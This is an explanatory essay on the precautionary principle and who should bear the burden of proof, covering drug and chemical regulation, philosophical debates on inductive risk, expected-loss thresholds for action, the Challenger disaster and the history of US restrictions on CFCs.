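A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials. It may begin the trials if the FDA does not object within 30 days. It then submits the trial results. The FDA must refuse approval if they fail to show that the drug is safe or do not provide substantial evidence that it works, even when the FDA cannot show that the drug is dangerous.

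Until 1962 a company also had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. The burden of proof was already on the company, but enforcing it depended on an official objecting in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling its American distributor that the application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Congress then changed the law so that a company had to wait for approval.

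The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007. Before then, about 100,000 chemicals already on the European market in 1981 could stay there without the tests required of new ones, and officials who suspected a problem had to investigate it themselves. REACH ended that arrangement, but who bears the burden of proof under it depends on the stage of the process.

| Procedure | What the company submits | To whom | If the evidence is missing |
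|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Laboratory, animal and human trial results | FDA | The drug stays off the market |
| REACH registration, from one tonne a year | Data on the chemical's properties and uses, with a safety assessment from ten tonnes | European Chemicals Agency | The company may not make or import it at that scale |
| REACH authorisation, for listed chemicals of very high concern | Evidence that it controls the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists | European Chemicals Agency, which advises the European Commission | The company must stop using it after a set date |

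Registration under REACH places a burden of production on the company, which must supply the data, but the agency does not certify the chemical as safe by accepting them. Authorisation adds a burden of persuasion. The EU can also restrict a chemical under REACH outside these procedures, but then the officials who propose the restriction must show an unacceptable risk. The burden on the company grows with the quantity it sells and with what people already know about the danger.

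None of these laws requires proof of complete safety, so they avoid the objection that such proof is impossible. Their weakness is that a company answers only the questions regulators have thought to ask. CFCs were attractive in the 1930s because they are barely toxic and do not burn. A strict safety review then would probably have approved them, because nobody was yet asking how they might affect the stratosphere.

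### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein, a law professor, accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly step on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment has some minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

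He objects that this rule gives no guidance. Banning a product may push people towards a more dangerous substitute or deprive them of something that protects them, and doing nothing leaves the original danger in place. Each option carries a possible risk, so the rule forbids all of them. He thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign.

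Steel describes the wider problem as a dilemma in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, since weak versions of the principle seem trivial and strong ones seem incoherent. He finds several of the usual replies inadequate. Supporters can require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet the same minimum. They can also say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but a government that imposes a ban is acting too.

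Sunstein's objection applies to a reversed burden only when it demands proof of safety for everything, including regulation, because that demand contradicts itself. US drug law avoids the contradiction by requiring proof for the drug but not for the decision to withhold it. The law therefore gives a definite answer when evidence is missing, although people may die because of the delay. A defender of a reversed burden therefore needs a reason to treat the product differently from the restriction, such as the maker's control of the evidence or the lack of consent. Those reasons are strong for only some products.

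### Two attempts to rescue the principle

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, limits precaution to certain cases and bases it on a rule called maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Used everywhere, maximin is far too cautious. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, it selects the first to avoid a possible loss of 1. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gardiner would apply it only when four conditions hold:

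- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition rules out taking precautions against a disaster merely because someone can imagine it. Hopster notes that other writers impose a similar condition, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement".

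Steel applies the principle to a wider range of cases but restricts which precautions it can recommend. His central idea is that the response should be proportional to how serious and how plausible the threat is. He makes this more exact by requiring consistency, which means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Each version specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what should follow. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, decision-makers should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects.

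Scientists genetically modified golden rice to contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Opponents fear that the rice's genes could spread and cause irreversible ecological damage. In 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals halted commercial growing until government agencies supplied proof of safety. Under the strong principle that Sunstein attacks, officials may neither allow the rice, because it might harm ecosystems, nor ban it, because a ban might leave children without the vitamin.

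Gardiner's rule avoids the contradiction because it doesn't apply to the rice. A ban guarantees that the rice will do no damage, but parents of malnourished children care a great deal about what it could offer beyond that, so his second condition fails. The condition might hold if vitamin pills or fortified food already reached every child, but then a ban would sacrifice little, and almost any sensible rule would permit it. Steel criticizes Gardiner's approach in general on these grounds, arguing that the conditions select easy decisions, while most environmental disputes involve hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and disputes that Gardiner's rule fits people's intuitions even about the central cases.

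Officials get more guidance from Steel's approach. Suppose they choose a version that requires action against any serious harm with a plausible scientific mechanism. They cannot use it to justify a ban if malnourished children have no other good source of the vitamin, because the harm to those children also meets the test. They could consistently require trial plots, separation from wild rice, and monitoring, unless these measures delayed the rice enough to cause the same harm. But if officials set the threshold at worldwide catastrophe, blindness and death among children in some countries no longer count, and they can justify a ban. Requiring consistency removes the contradiction but does not determine the threshold, and the outcome in this example depends on the threshold.

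### The argument from ruin

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb, with Read and other colleagues, argues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that anyone whose action might cause severe global harm must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They base this on the mathematics of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and has to leave the game.

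If an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and more than 99% after 50,000. A society that accepts each such risk because it is small will almost certainly destroy itself eventually. Past survival provides little reassurance, because the disaster itself may be the first clear evidence of the danger. Taleb and colleagues add that the harm of ruin lasts forever and is therefore effectively infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

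They apply this only to harms that can spread through a whole system and that have "fat tails", meaning a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Human wealth has a fat tail, since one person can own more than billions of others together, while human weight does not. They answer the charge that their rule would keep people at home by pointing out that someone who steps in front of a car does not cause everyone else to do so. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its accidents stay local, and they also exempt vaccines. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which farmers grow across huge areas. They compare defending such crops as a remedy for famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

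The main objection to treating the harm as infinite is that the same reasoning also applies to precautions. A ban on modified crops has at least a remote chance of contributing to human extinction, for instance if harvests fail and hungry states go to war. Multiplying that chance by an infinite harm also gives an infinite expected loss, so, as in Sunstein's problem, comparing planting with banning gives no answer.

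Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating some risks as practically zero. Trillions of small variations have occurred in nature over billions of years without ending life, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end it. This is sensible, but if people may ignore some tiny probabilities, the mere possibility of ruin no longer decides the matter. The formula for repeated risks doesn't restore the argument, because it assumes that people keep taking risks of the same size, *p*. If each attempt carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2 in 10,000 however many attempts people made.

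Whether modified crops pose a negligible risk is partly a question of biology. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia objects that the paper imagines modified genes producing one crop that the whole world plants and a disease then destroys, while ignoring the biological limits on such a chain of events. Taleb and his co-authors had anticipated complaints about their expertise, and replied that nobody consults a carpenter about the odds at roulette. But those odds follow from the design of the wheel, whereas finding out how far a gene spreads and what it does to other plants requires research on crops. Anyone who applies the ruin argument to golden rice therefore still has to estimate how likely the rice is to cause a worldwide disaster.

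## How probable must a danger be before action is justified?

A regulator who knows that a product has a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster still has to decide whether 1% is enough to restrict it. That depends on what the restriction costs and how much harm it prevents. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make any part of this decision.

### Who decides when the evidence is strong enough?

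The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave it to others to decide how much evidence is enough. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and since no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to make that judgment themselves. It depends on how serious a mistake would be. A chemist should want strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but a factory inspector can pass a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

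Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk, a term the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe, or refuses to, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist instead tell both how probable it is that the vaccine is safe and let each decide whether that is high enough.

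Weather forecasting provides some evidence for his view. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared two kinds of forecast of heavy rain in Europe. One was a single yes-or-no forecast of whether rain would exceed 5 millimetres. The other was a probability, calculated by running a weather model many times and counting how often the rain exceeded that amount. The probabilities were more useful however much protection cost compared with the losses rain would cause. When protection was very cheap or very expensive compared with those losses, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often such rain usually falls. However, forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days of weather, and nobody can do that for a worldwide disaster.

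Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. His answer works for private belief, because someone can be fairly confident of rain without accepting any claim about the exact probability, but it works less well for a published figure that other people will use.

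The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objected that scientists make choices that carry inductive risk, the risk of being wrong, long before they report their results. Her main example is a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the EPA, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about some slides and classified those by majority vote.

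A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who counts them all as cancer. Hiding the doses would not fully solve this, because higher doses also damage the liver in ways pathologists can recognise under the microscope. The choice had consequences, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count. An official who receives only a final probability cannot see such choices. Douglas also argues that people treat scientists as authorities, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes.

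Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey's reply to Rudner succeeds. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but thinks that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments must still make value judgments.

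Douglas is right that the choices exist, but scientists can often report them instead of settling them. The pathologists could have published two counts of cancers, one that included every doubtful growth and one that included none. The choice would matter only if the two counts led to different regulations, and officials would then know that they had a decision to make. This is impractical in a study with hundreds of such choices, where scientists have to use their judgment and explain the choices that matter most.

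A scientist who warns of a danger should therefore keep the estimate separate from the recommendation. Suppose a chemist thinks a danger is 2% likely but says 10%, because missing it would be terrible. A regulator who has already chosen a low threshold for the same reason will then count the same caution twice. John, in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, argues that the argument from inductive risk does not apply when scientists address the public. Members of the public, like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, have different things to lose. Scientists can still speak before they are sure. They can say, "I think this is about 2% likely, and I think that is enough to justify a limit," so that listeners can accept the estimate or the recommendation without the other.

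### Calculating the action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of danger above which a given precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and if the danger is real it removes a fraction *r* of the loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*. Taking the precaution costs *C* and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The precaution is the better choice when:

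*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to:

*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Palmer and Richardson say that a precaution that prevents the whole loss is justified when the probability of bad weather (*p*) is greater than the cost of the precaution (*C*) divided by the loss (*L*), or *p* > *C*/*L*. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, people should protect themselves whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

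Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion and would prevent half of a $10 trillion loss. The threshold for action is $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2%. A regulator should impose the restriction if the danger is more than 0.2% likely, even if the danger is probably not real.

| What changes | Low value | High value | Threshold at the low value | Threshold at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
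| Cost of the precaution, *C* | $2 billion | $50 billion | 0.04% | 1% |
| Fraction of the loss removed, *r* | 0.1 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss, *L* | $100 billion | $1,000 trillion | 20% | 0.002% |

Doubling the cost doubles the threshold, and so does halving the loss or the fraction removed. Since the inputs have equal effects in proportion, the most uncertain one matters most, and that is usually the loss. Companies can estimate what a restriction would cost them. The fraction removed, *r*, cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect precaution would only halve the threshold in this example. But estimates of the loss from a worldwide disaster can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because people disagree about how to value deaths and future generations. The fraction removed matters most when it may be close to zero. If one country bans a gas and others release enough extra to offset the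 ban, no probability of danger can justify it.

The formula assumes one size of loss when there may be many, and it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100 billion. It also adds together costs and losses that fall on different people, so it leaves out the argument that makers owe something to those they expose to a risk.

With those limits, the calculation can replace part of an uneven burden of proof, because it already accounts for a missed danger being much worse than a false alarm. But someone still has to supply the evidence for *p*, and regulators need a default decision if nobody can.

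### When is it worth waiting for a study?

Regulators can often wait for more research before deciding. Suppose the danger is likely enough to justify a precaution now, but a study might rule it out. Let *q* be the chance that the study rules out the danger if it is not real, and let *D* be the extra loss from the delay if it is real. A regulator who waits will take the precaution unless the study rules out the danger.

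Waiting saves *C* if the danger is false and the study clears it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Waiting costs *D* if the danger is real. Waiting therefore pays when:

(1 − *p*)*qC* > *pD*

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.8 and *C* = $10 billion, the expected saving from waiting is 0.9 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $7.2 billion. Since the danger is 10% likely to be real, waiting pays only if *D* is under $72 billion, which is 0.72% of a $10 trillion loss. If the delay reduced the share of that loss that the precaution could remove from 50% to 49%, *D* would be $100 billion and the regulator should act immediately.

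Doctors face a similar problem when they choose between treating a patient now, ordering a test first, and doing neither. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for this choice. Below the lower one, the doctor should do neither. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between them, the doctor should test. In the example above, with *D* at $72 billion, the lower threshold is about 0.04% and the upper one is 10%. A longer delay narrows the gap. If the delay would add about $4 trillion to the loss, the gap disappears, and any danger likely enough to justify the precaution justifies it without a study.

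These calculations assume that the study is free, that the delay does not change the cost of the precaution, and that the study never clears a real danger. The last assumption matters most. Suppose the study wrongly clears 5% of real dangers. If it finds nothing, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.7%, which is still above the action threshold of 0.2%. The regulator should therefore take the precaution whatever the study finds, so waiting for it achieves nothing. Even if the delay did no harm, waiting would be worthwhile only if the study missed fewer than about 1.4% of real dangers.

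The National Academies describe a patient whose exercise test would raise the probability of disease to 98% if abnormal and lower it to 76% if normal. Many doctors would treat the patient either way, so they would skip the test. Likewise, anyone who proposes to delay a precaution for more research should be able to name a result that would change the decision and say how likely the research is to produce it.

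### Choosing between stronger and weaker responses

Governments can also respond to a danger in stages. They can hold a hearing, pay for a study, impose an easily lifted limit, or ban the activity. Each response has its own cost and requires a different probability of danger to justify it. The table uses invented figures and a loss of $10 trillion. A hearing or a study prevents no harm directly, but it may lead to action that would not otherwise happen.

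| Response | Cost | Fraction of the loss removed | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the response above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | – |
| Study | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Reversible limit | $10 billion | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ban | $200 billion | 90% | 2.2% | 4.75% |

The last column divides the extra cost of each response by the extra loss it removes, because comparing each response only with doing nothing can be misleading. At a probability of 3%, a ban costs $200 billion and prevents an expected loss of $270 billion, so it is better than doing nothing. But the limit costs only $10 billion and prevents an expected loss of $150 billion, which leaves people $70 billion better off than the ban does. Supporters of a ban often show that it is better than inaction, but they also need to show that it is better than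 the next strongest measure.

The cost of a reversible limit depends on how long it lasts. A limit that costs $1 billion a year will cost $10 billion over a decade, but only $2 billion if a study rules out the danger after two years and officials lift the limit. Officials can therefore justify a temporary limit at a lower probability of harm than a permanent one, provided they lift it when the evidence changes.

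Investigation can be worthwhile even when it will probably find nothing. Jeffrey illustrated this with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends inquiry against the suggestion that it cannot succeed. Jeffrey calculated that if the knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking is rational even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks that scientists and journalists need a slogan, as memorable as "correlation is not causation", for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He was replying to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of a future AI catastrophe. In his view, when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be uneven too.

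Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring, an elastic seal in one of the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket company Thiokol, had warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been required to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a flight review normally required proof that it was safe.

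In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. Price describes management's figure as a target, but Feynman reports it as an estimate. Feynman pointed out that if management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

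The two estimates could lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that delaying a launch costs $5 million and removes half of the risk of a loss worth $10 billion. The threshold for action is then 1 in 1,000. The engineers' figure is ten times higher, which justifies a delay, while management's is 100 times lower, which justifies launching. Even if the managers had valued the shuttle and its crew at $100 billion, the threshold would have been 1 in 10,000 and their figure would still have justified launching. *Challenger* is only partly an example of people setting the threshold too high, because a lower one would not have helped managers who were so wrong about the probability.

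The managers had good evidence that their figure was too low. Feynman cites a launch-range safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. He thought special care might reduce the failure rate for a solid-fuel rocket to just below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials dismissed the record because those rockets had carried no crew. When hot gas eroded a third of the way into an O-ring on an earlier flight, they said the seal had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

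Later studies suggest that even the engineers were too optimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a study for NASA immediately after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of a retrospective NASA study that put it at 1 in 10 for *Challenger*'s last flight and the 15 before it. NASA had resisted calculating such risks before the accident. Its former head of reliability said that "statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

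Price's slogan works best as a reason to listen and investigate, because it refers only to the size of the disaster. The probability needed to justify a restriction also depends on its cost and whether it would work. A small chance of a very large disaster nearly always justifies a hearing, but it may not justify a ban that costs hundreds of billions of dollars and half the world ignores.

### Very small chances of very large losses

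In the formula, the threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows, so someone could exploit it by threatening a large enough loss. A stranger might ask you for $10 and threaten to use magical powers to kill a million people if you refuse. You think there is a tiny chance that he is telling the truth. If a million deaths are not enough to persuade you, he can threaten a trillion, or more, until the expected loss from refusing is larger than $10. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

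Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection to his principle. He answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the problem does not arise for warnings, such as those about AI, whose supporters claim probabilities far from tiny. This answer deals with the stranger, who has no expertise, but it helps less when real experts disagree about whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

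Another answer is that larger threats deserve less belief. If making the threat ten times larger makes it 100 times less believable, each tenfold increase cuts the expected loss by 90%, and the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. Most scientific warnings also differ from the stranger's threat because the scientists cannot choose the size of the loss. The amount of ozone that a gas destroys, for example, depends on its chemistry and the quantity released. But when a calculation gives a very low probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be higher than that probability.

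In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, about a related problem in standard economic models of climate change. These models assume that extra income is worth more to people who have less. In many of them, the value of a little extra consumption is proportional to e^(−*ηY*), where *Y* is the logarithm of what people can consume in the future and *η* is a positive number that measures how fast the value rises as people become poorer. To decide how much to sacrifice today, an economist averages this value over all possible futures.

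If *Y* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, the average is finite. But researchers have to estimate the spread of possible climate outcomes from limited data. The resulting uncertainty gives *Y* a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. As *Y* falls, e^(−*ηY*) then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything they have to make the worst futures slightly better.

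Weitzman did not take the infinite average literally. Economists can make it finite by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum, but the result then depends heavily on that minimum, and there is little evidence for choosing one. He concluded that economists should be much less confident in cost-benefit studies that leave out the worst outcomes.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of extra consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, people would pay almost any amount to reduce even the tiniest chance of losing everything, from any cause, and they do not. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his own model and found that a catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, warming did very severe damage,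 and governments failed to respond as they learned about both.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the form of the model rather than from anything known about the climate. His point about learning is weaker because it depends on governments noticing the problem and responding in time to prevent most of the damage. Weitzman's practical warning also holds without the infinity. A study of only the most likely outcome can miss most of the danger, because a 1% chance of losing $1,000 trillion adds as much to the expected loss as a certain loss of $10 trillion.

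### What if nobody knows the probability?

The formula needs a number for *p*, and people sometimes invent one. Even specialists' estimates can differ widely. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. The engines had already run for about 250,000 seconds. Estimates for something nobody has built or observed are likely to be worse.

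Price replies that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, that decision-makers have nothing better to use, and that doing nothing is also a choice. A regulator can often decide without an exact figure by calculating the threshold first. If the threshold is 0.2% and credible estimates run from 1% to 30%, the disagreement does not affect the decision because every estimate is above the threshold. Estimates from 0.001% to 5% would fall on both sides of it, which would give the regulator a good reason to pay for research or choose a cheaper precaution with a lower threshold.

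Scientists who cannot justify a probability can still state a conclusion along with its uncertainties and the assumptions it depends on, which *Inductive Risk* lists among the replies to Rudner. This is more honest than inventing a figure, but the regulator then has to judge whether "possible but unconfirmed" means more or less than 0.2%.

Decision-makers could also ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as Stephen Gardiner recommends in some cases. Jeffrey considered a similar rule and called it extremely pessimistic, because it treats nature as an opponent who wants people to lose. He allowed that such caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had yet explained when. Gardiner tries to do so with four conditions, but one of them still requires someone to judge which outcomes are realistic.

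### When the precaution could also cause a disaster

So far the precaution has had a known cost. Suppose instead that it also has a probability *s* of causing a separate loss *M*. The expected cost of acting rises from *C* to *C* + *sM*, and the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*C* + *sM*)/(*rL*)

The precaution in the earlier example costs $10 billion and removes half of a $10 trillion loss, so it is justified if the chance of that loss exceeds 0.2%. If the precaution also has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss itself, the threshold doubles to 0.4%. A 1% chance raises it to 2.2%, and a 10% chance raises it to about 20%. At that point the direct cost hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on how likely the two disasters are relative to each other.

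In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Large asteroids very rarely hit the planet, so Sagan and Ostro feared that misuse of the system could be a greater danger than the asteroids. The principle that a worse disaster justifies action at a lower probability applies equally to both dangers, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to build the system. Searching for dangerous asteroids with telescopes is cheaper and much harder to misuse, so a government can justify that at a far lower probability of impact.

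## How did the United States come to restrict CFCs before ozone loss had been measured?

In December 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Scientists did not confirm that ozone was thinning worldwide until 1988. Until then, the ban depended on a chain of chemical reasoning. Scientists had at first tested some steps in the atmosphere and others only in laboratories.

### The prediction, link by link

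According to Physics Today (1995), the British scientist James Lovelock showed in 1973 that roughly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. He was using the gases to trace how air moves around the planet, and nobody then thought they were dangerous. Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had heard about Lovelock's early findings in 1972 and wondered where the gases would end up. In 1973 he gave the problem to Molina, who had just joined his laboratory.

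Neither man had a background in atmospheric science, but other researchers had already published all the data they needed. According to Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, they finished the work in four months. The loss they calculated was so large that they first assumed they had made a mistake. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, a paper in the journal *Nature*, set out a prediction with four links:

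1. CFCs persist. They barely dissolve in water or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so rain does not remove them and they build up.
2. They rise. Over several years, moving air carries them into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 to 16 kilometres up.
3. Ultraviolet light splits them. Above about 25 kilometres they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that does not reach the air below, and it breaks off chlorine atoms.
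4. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up.

The fourth link is a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms. In the first reaction, a chlorine atom removes one, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of hydrogen chloride, which can sink to the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out.

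Sunlight constantly makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen, and natural reactions constantly destroy it. The amount of ozone settles where the two rates balance. Extra chlorine speeds up the destruction but not the formation, so ozone settles at a lower level. In some models, the eventual loss was about 7% if CFC releases continued at the 1972 rate, while Rowland expected 7 to 13%.

### What scientists had observed by 1975

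| Part of the prediction | Evidence by late 1975 |
|---|---|
| CFCs persist in the lower atmosphere | Observed: the amount in the air was consistent with the total ever released |
| They rise into the stratosphere | Observed: aircraft and balloons had found them there |
| Ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine | Shown in laboratories, with indirect support from balloon measurements |
| Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle | Shown in laboratories, but nobody had measured chlorine atoms or chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere |
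| Average ozone falls | Not observed, and the predicted loss was still too small to detect |

The indirect support came from two sets of measurements described in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975). Two research groups measured CFC concentrations at different heights and found that CFC-11 disappeared at a lower altitude than CFC-12, the other main CFC. The results agreed well with the predicted breakdown by sunlight. Another researcher, Alan Lazrus, found that hydrogen chloride made up a larger share of the air at higher altitudes. If it had all come from below, its share should have fallen with altitude, so something in the stratosphere was probably releasing chlorine.

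Several groups calculated the ozone loss separately, and their results agreed to within a factor of about two. However, the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere reported that all the groups' models used the same recommended reaction rates and Molina and Rowland's figures for how CFCs absorb light. The agreement was good evidence that the arithmetic was right, but an error in a shared figure would have affected every group's result.

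Chemists knew the rate of one important reaction only to within a factor of ten. That rate determines how much hydroxyl (OH) the stratosphere contains, and hydroxyl can free chlorine from hydrogen chloride, allowing it to destroy ozone again. In one model, using the low end of the range instead of the high end would have roughly doubled the predicted ozone loss. By October 1975 chemists had also revised three other rates. One revision made the predicted loss about 1.4 times larger, and the other two together roughly halved it. Rowland said his prediction was essentially unchanged, although these three revisions alone would have lowered it by about 30%.

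Molina and Rowland had overestimated how quickly ozone would fall and how long the loss would last, and they later corrected some of the reaction rates. But the disputed figures affected the size of the loss much more than whether it would happen. The task force found reason for concern even in the most optimistic estimates.

### How the warning reached the public

The *Nature* paper attracted little public notice when it appeared in June 1974. That September, Molina and Rowland held a press conference at the American Chemical Society's meeting in Atlantic City. Rowland warned that 10% of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years, and newspapers around the country reported the warning. He and Molina then testified before Congress and state legislatures. In 1975 and 1976, Senators Dale Bumpers and Pete Domenici held nine hearings on ozone.

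In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for an immediate ban on spray cans that used CFCs. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the commission had 120 days to answer and had to ban any product it found to present an "unreasonable risk of injury". The commission put off its answer until the federal task force had reported. NRDC sued in May 1975 to force a decision, and the commission rejected the petition in July.

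Many shoppers had already stopped buying spray cans. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year but fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975. The whole fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30%. The article attributes this to bad publicity, though a recession probably contributed. In June 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Customers who switched to roll-on deodorants or pump sprays also reduced the cost of a ban.

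### "Innocent until proven guilty"

On the day the task force published its report, an industry group claimed that CFCs were innocent until proven guilty and accused the report of prejudging the question. Rowland answered such arguments by pointing out that the industry's claim of safety was also only a hypothesis.

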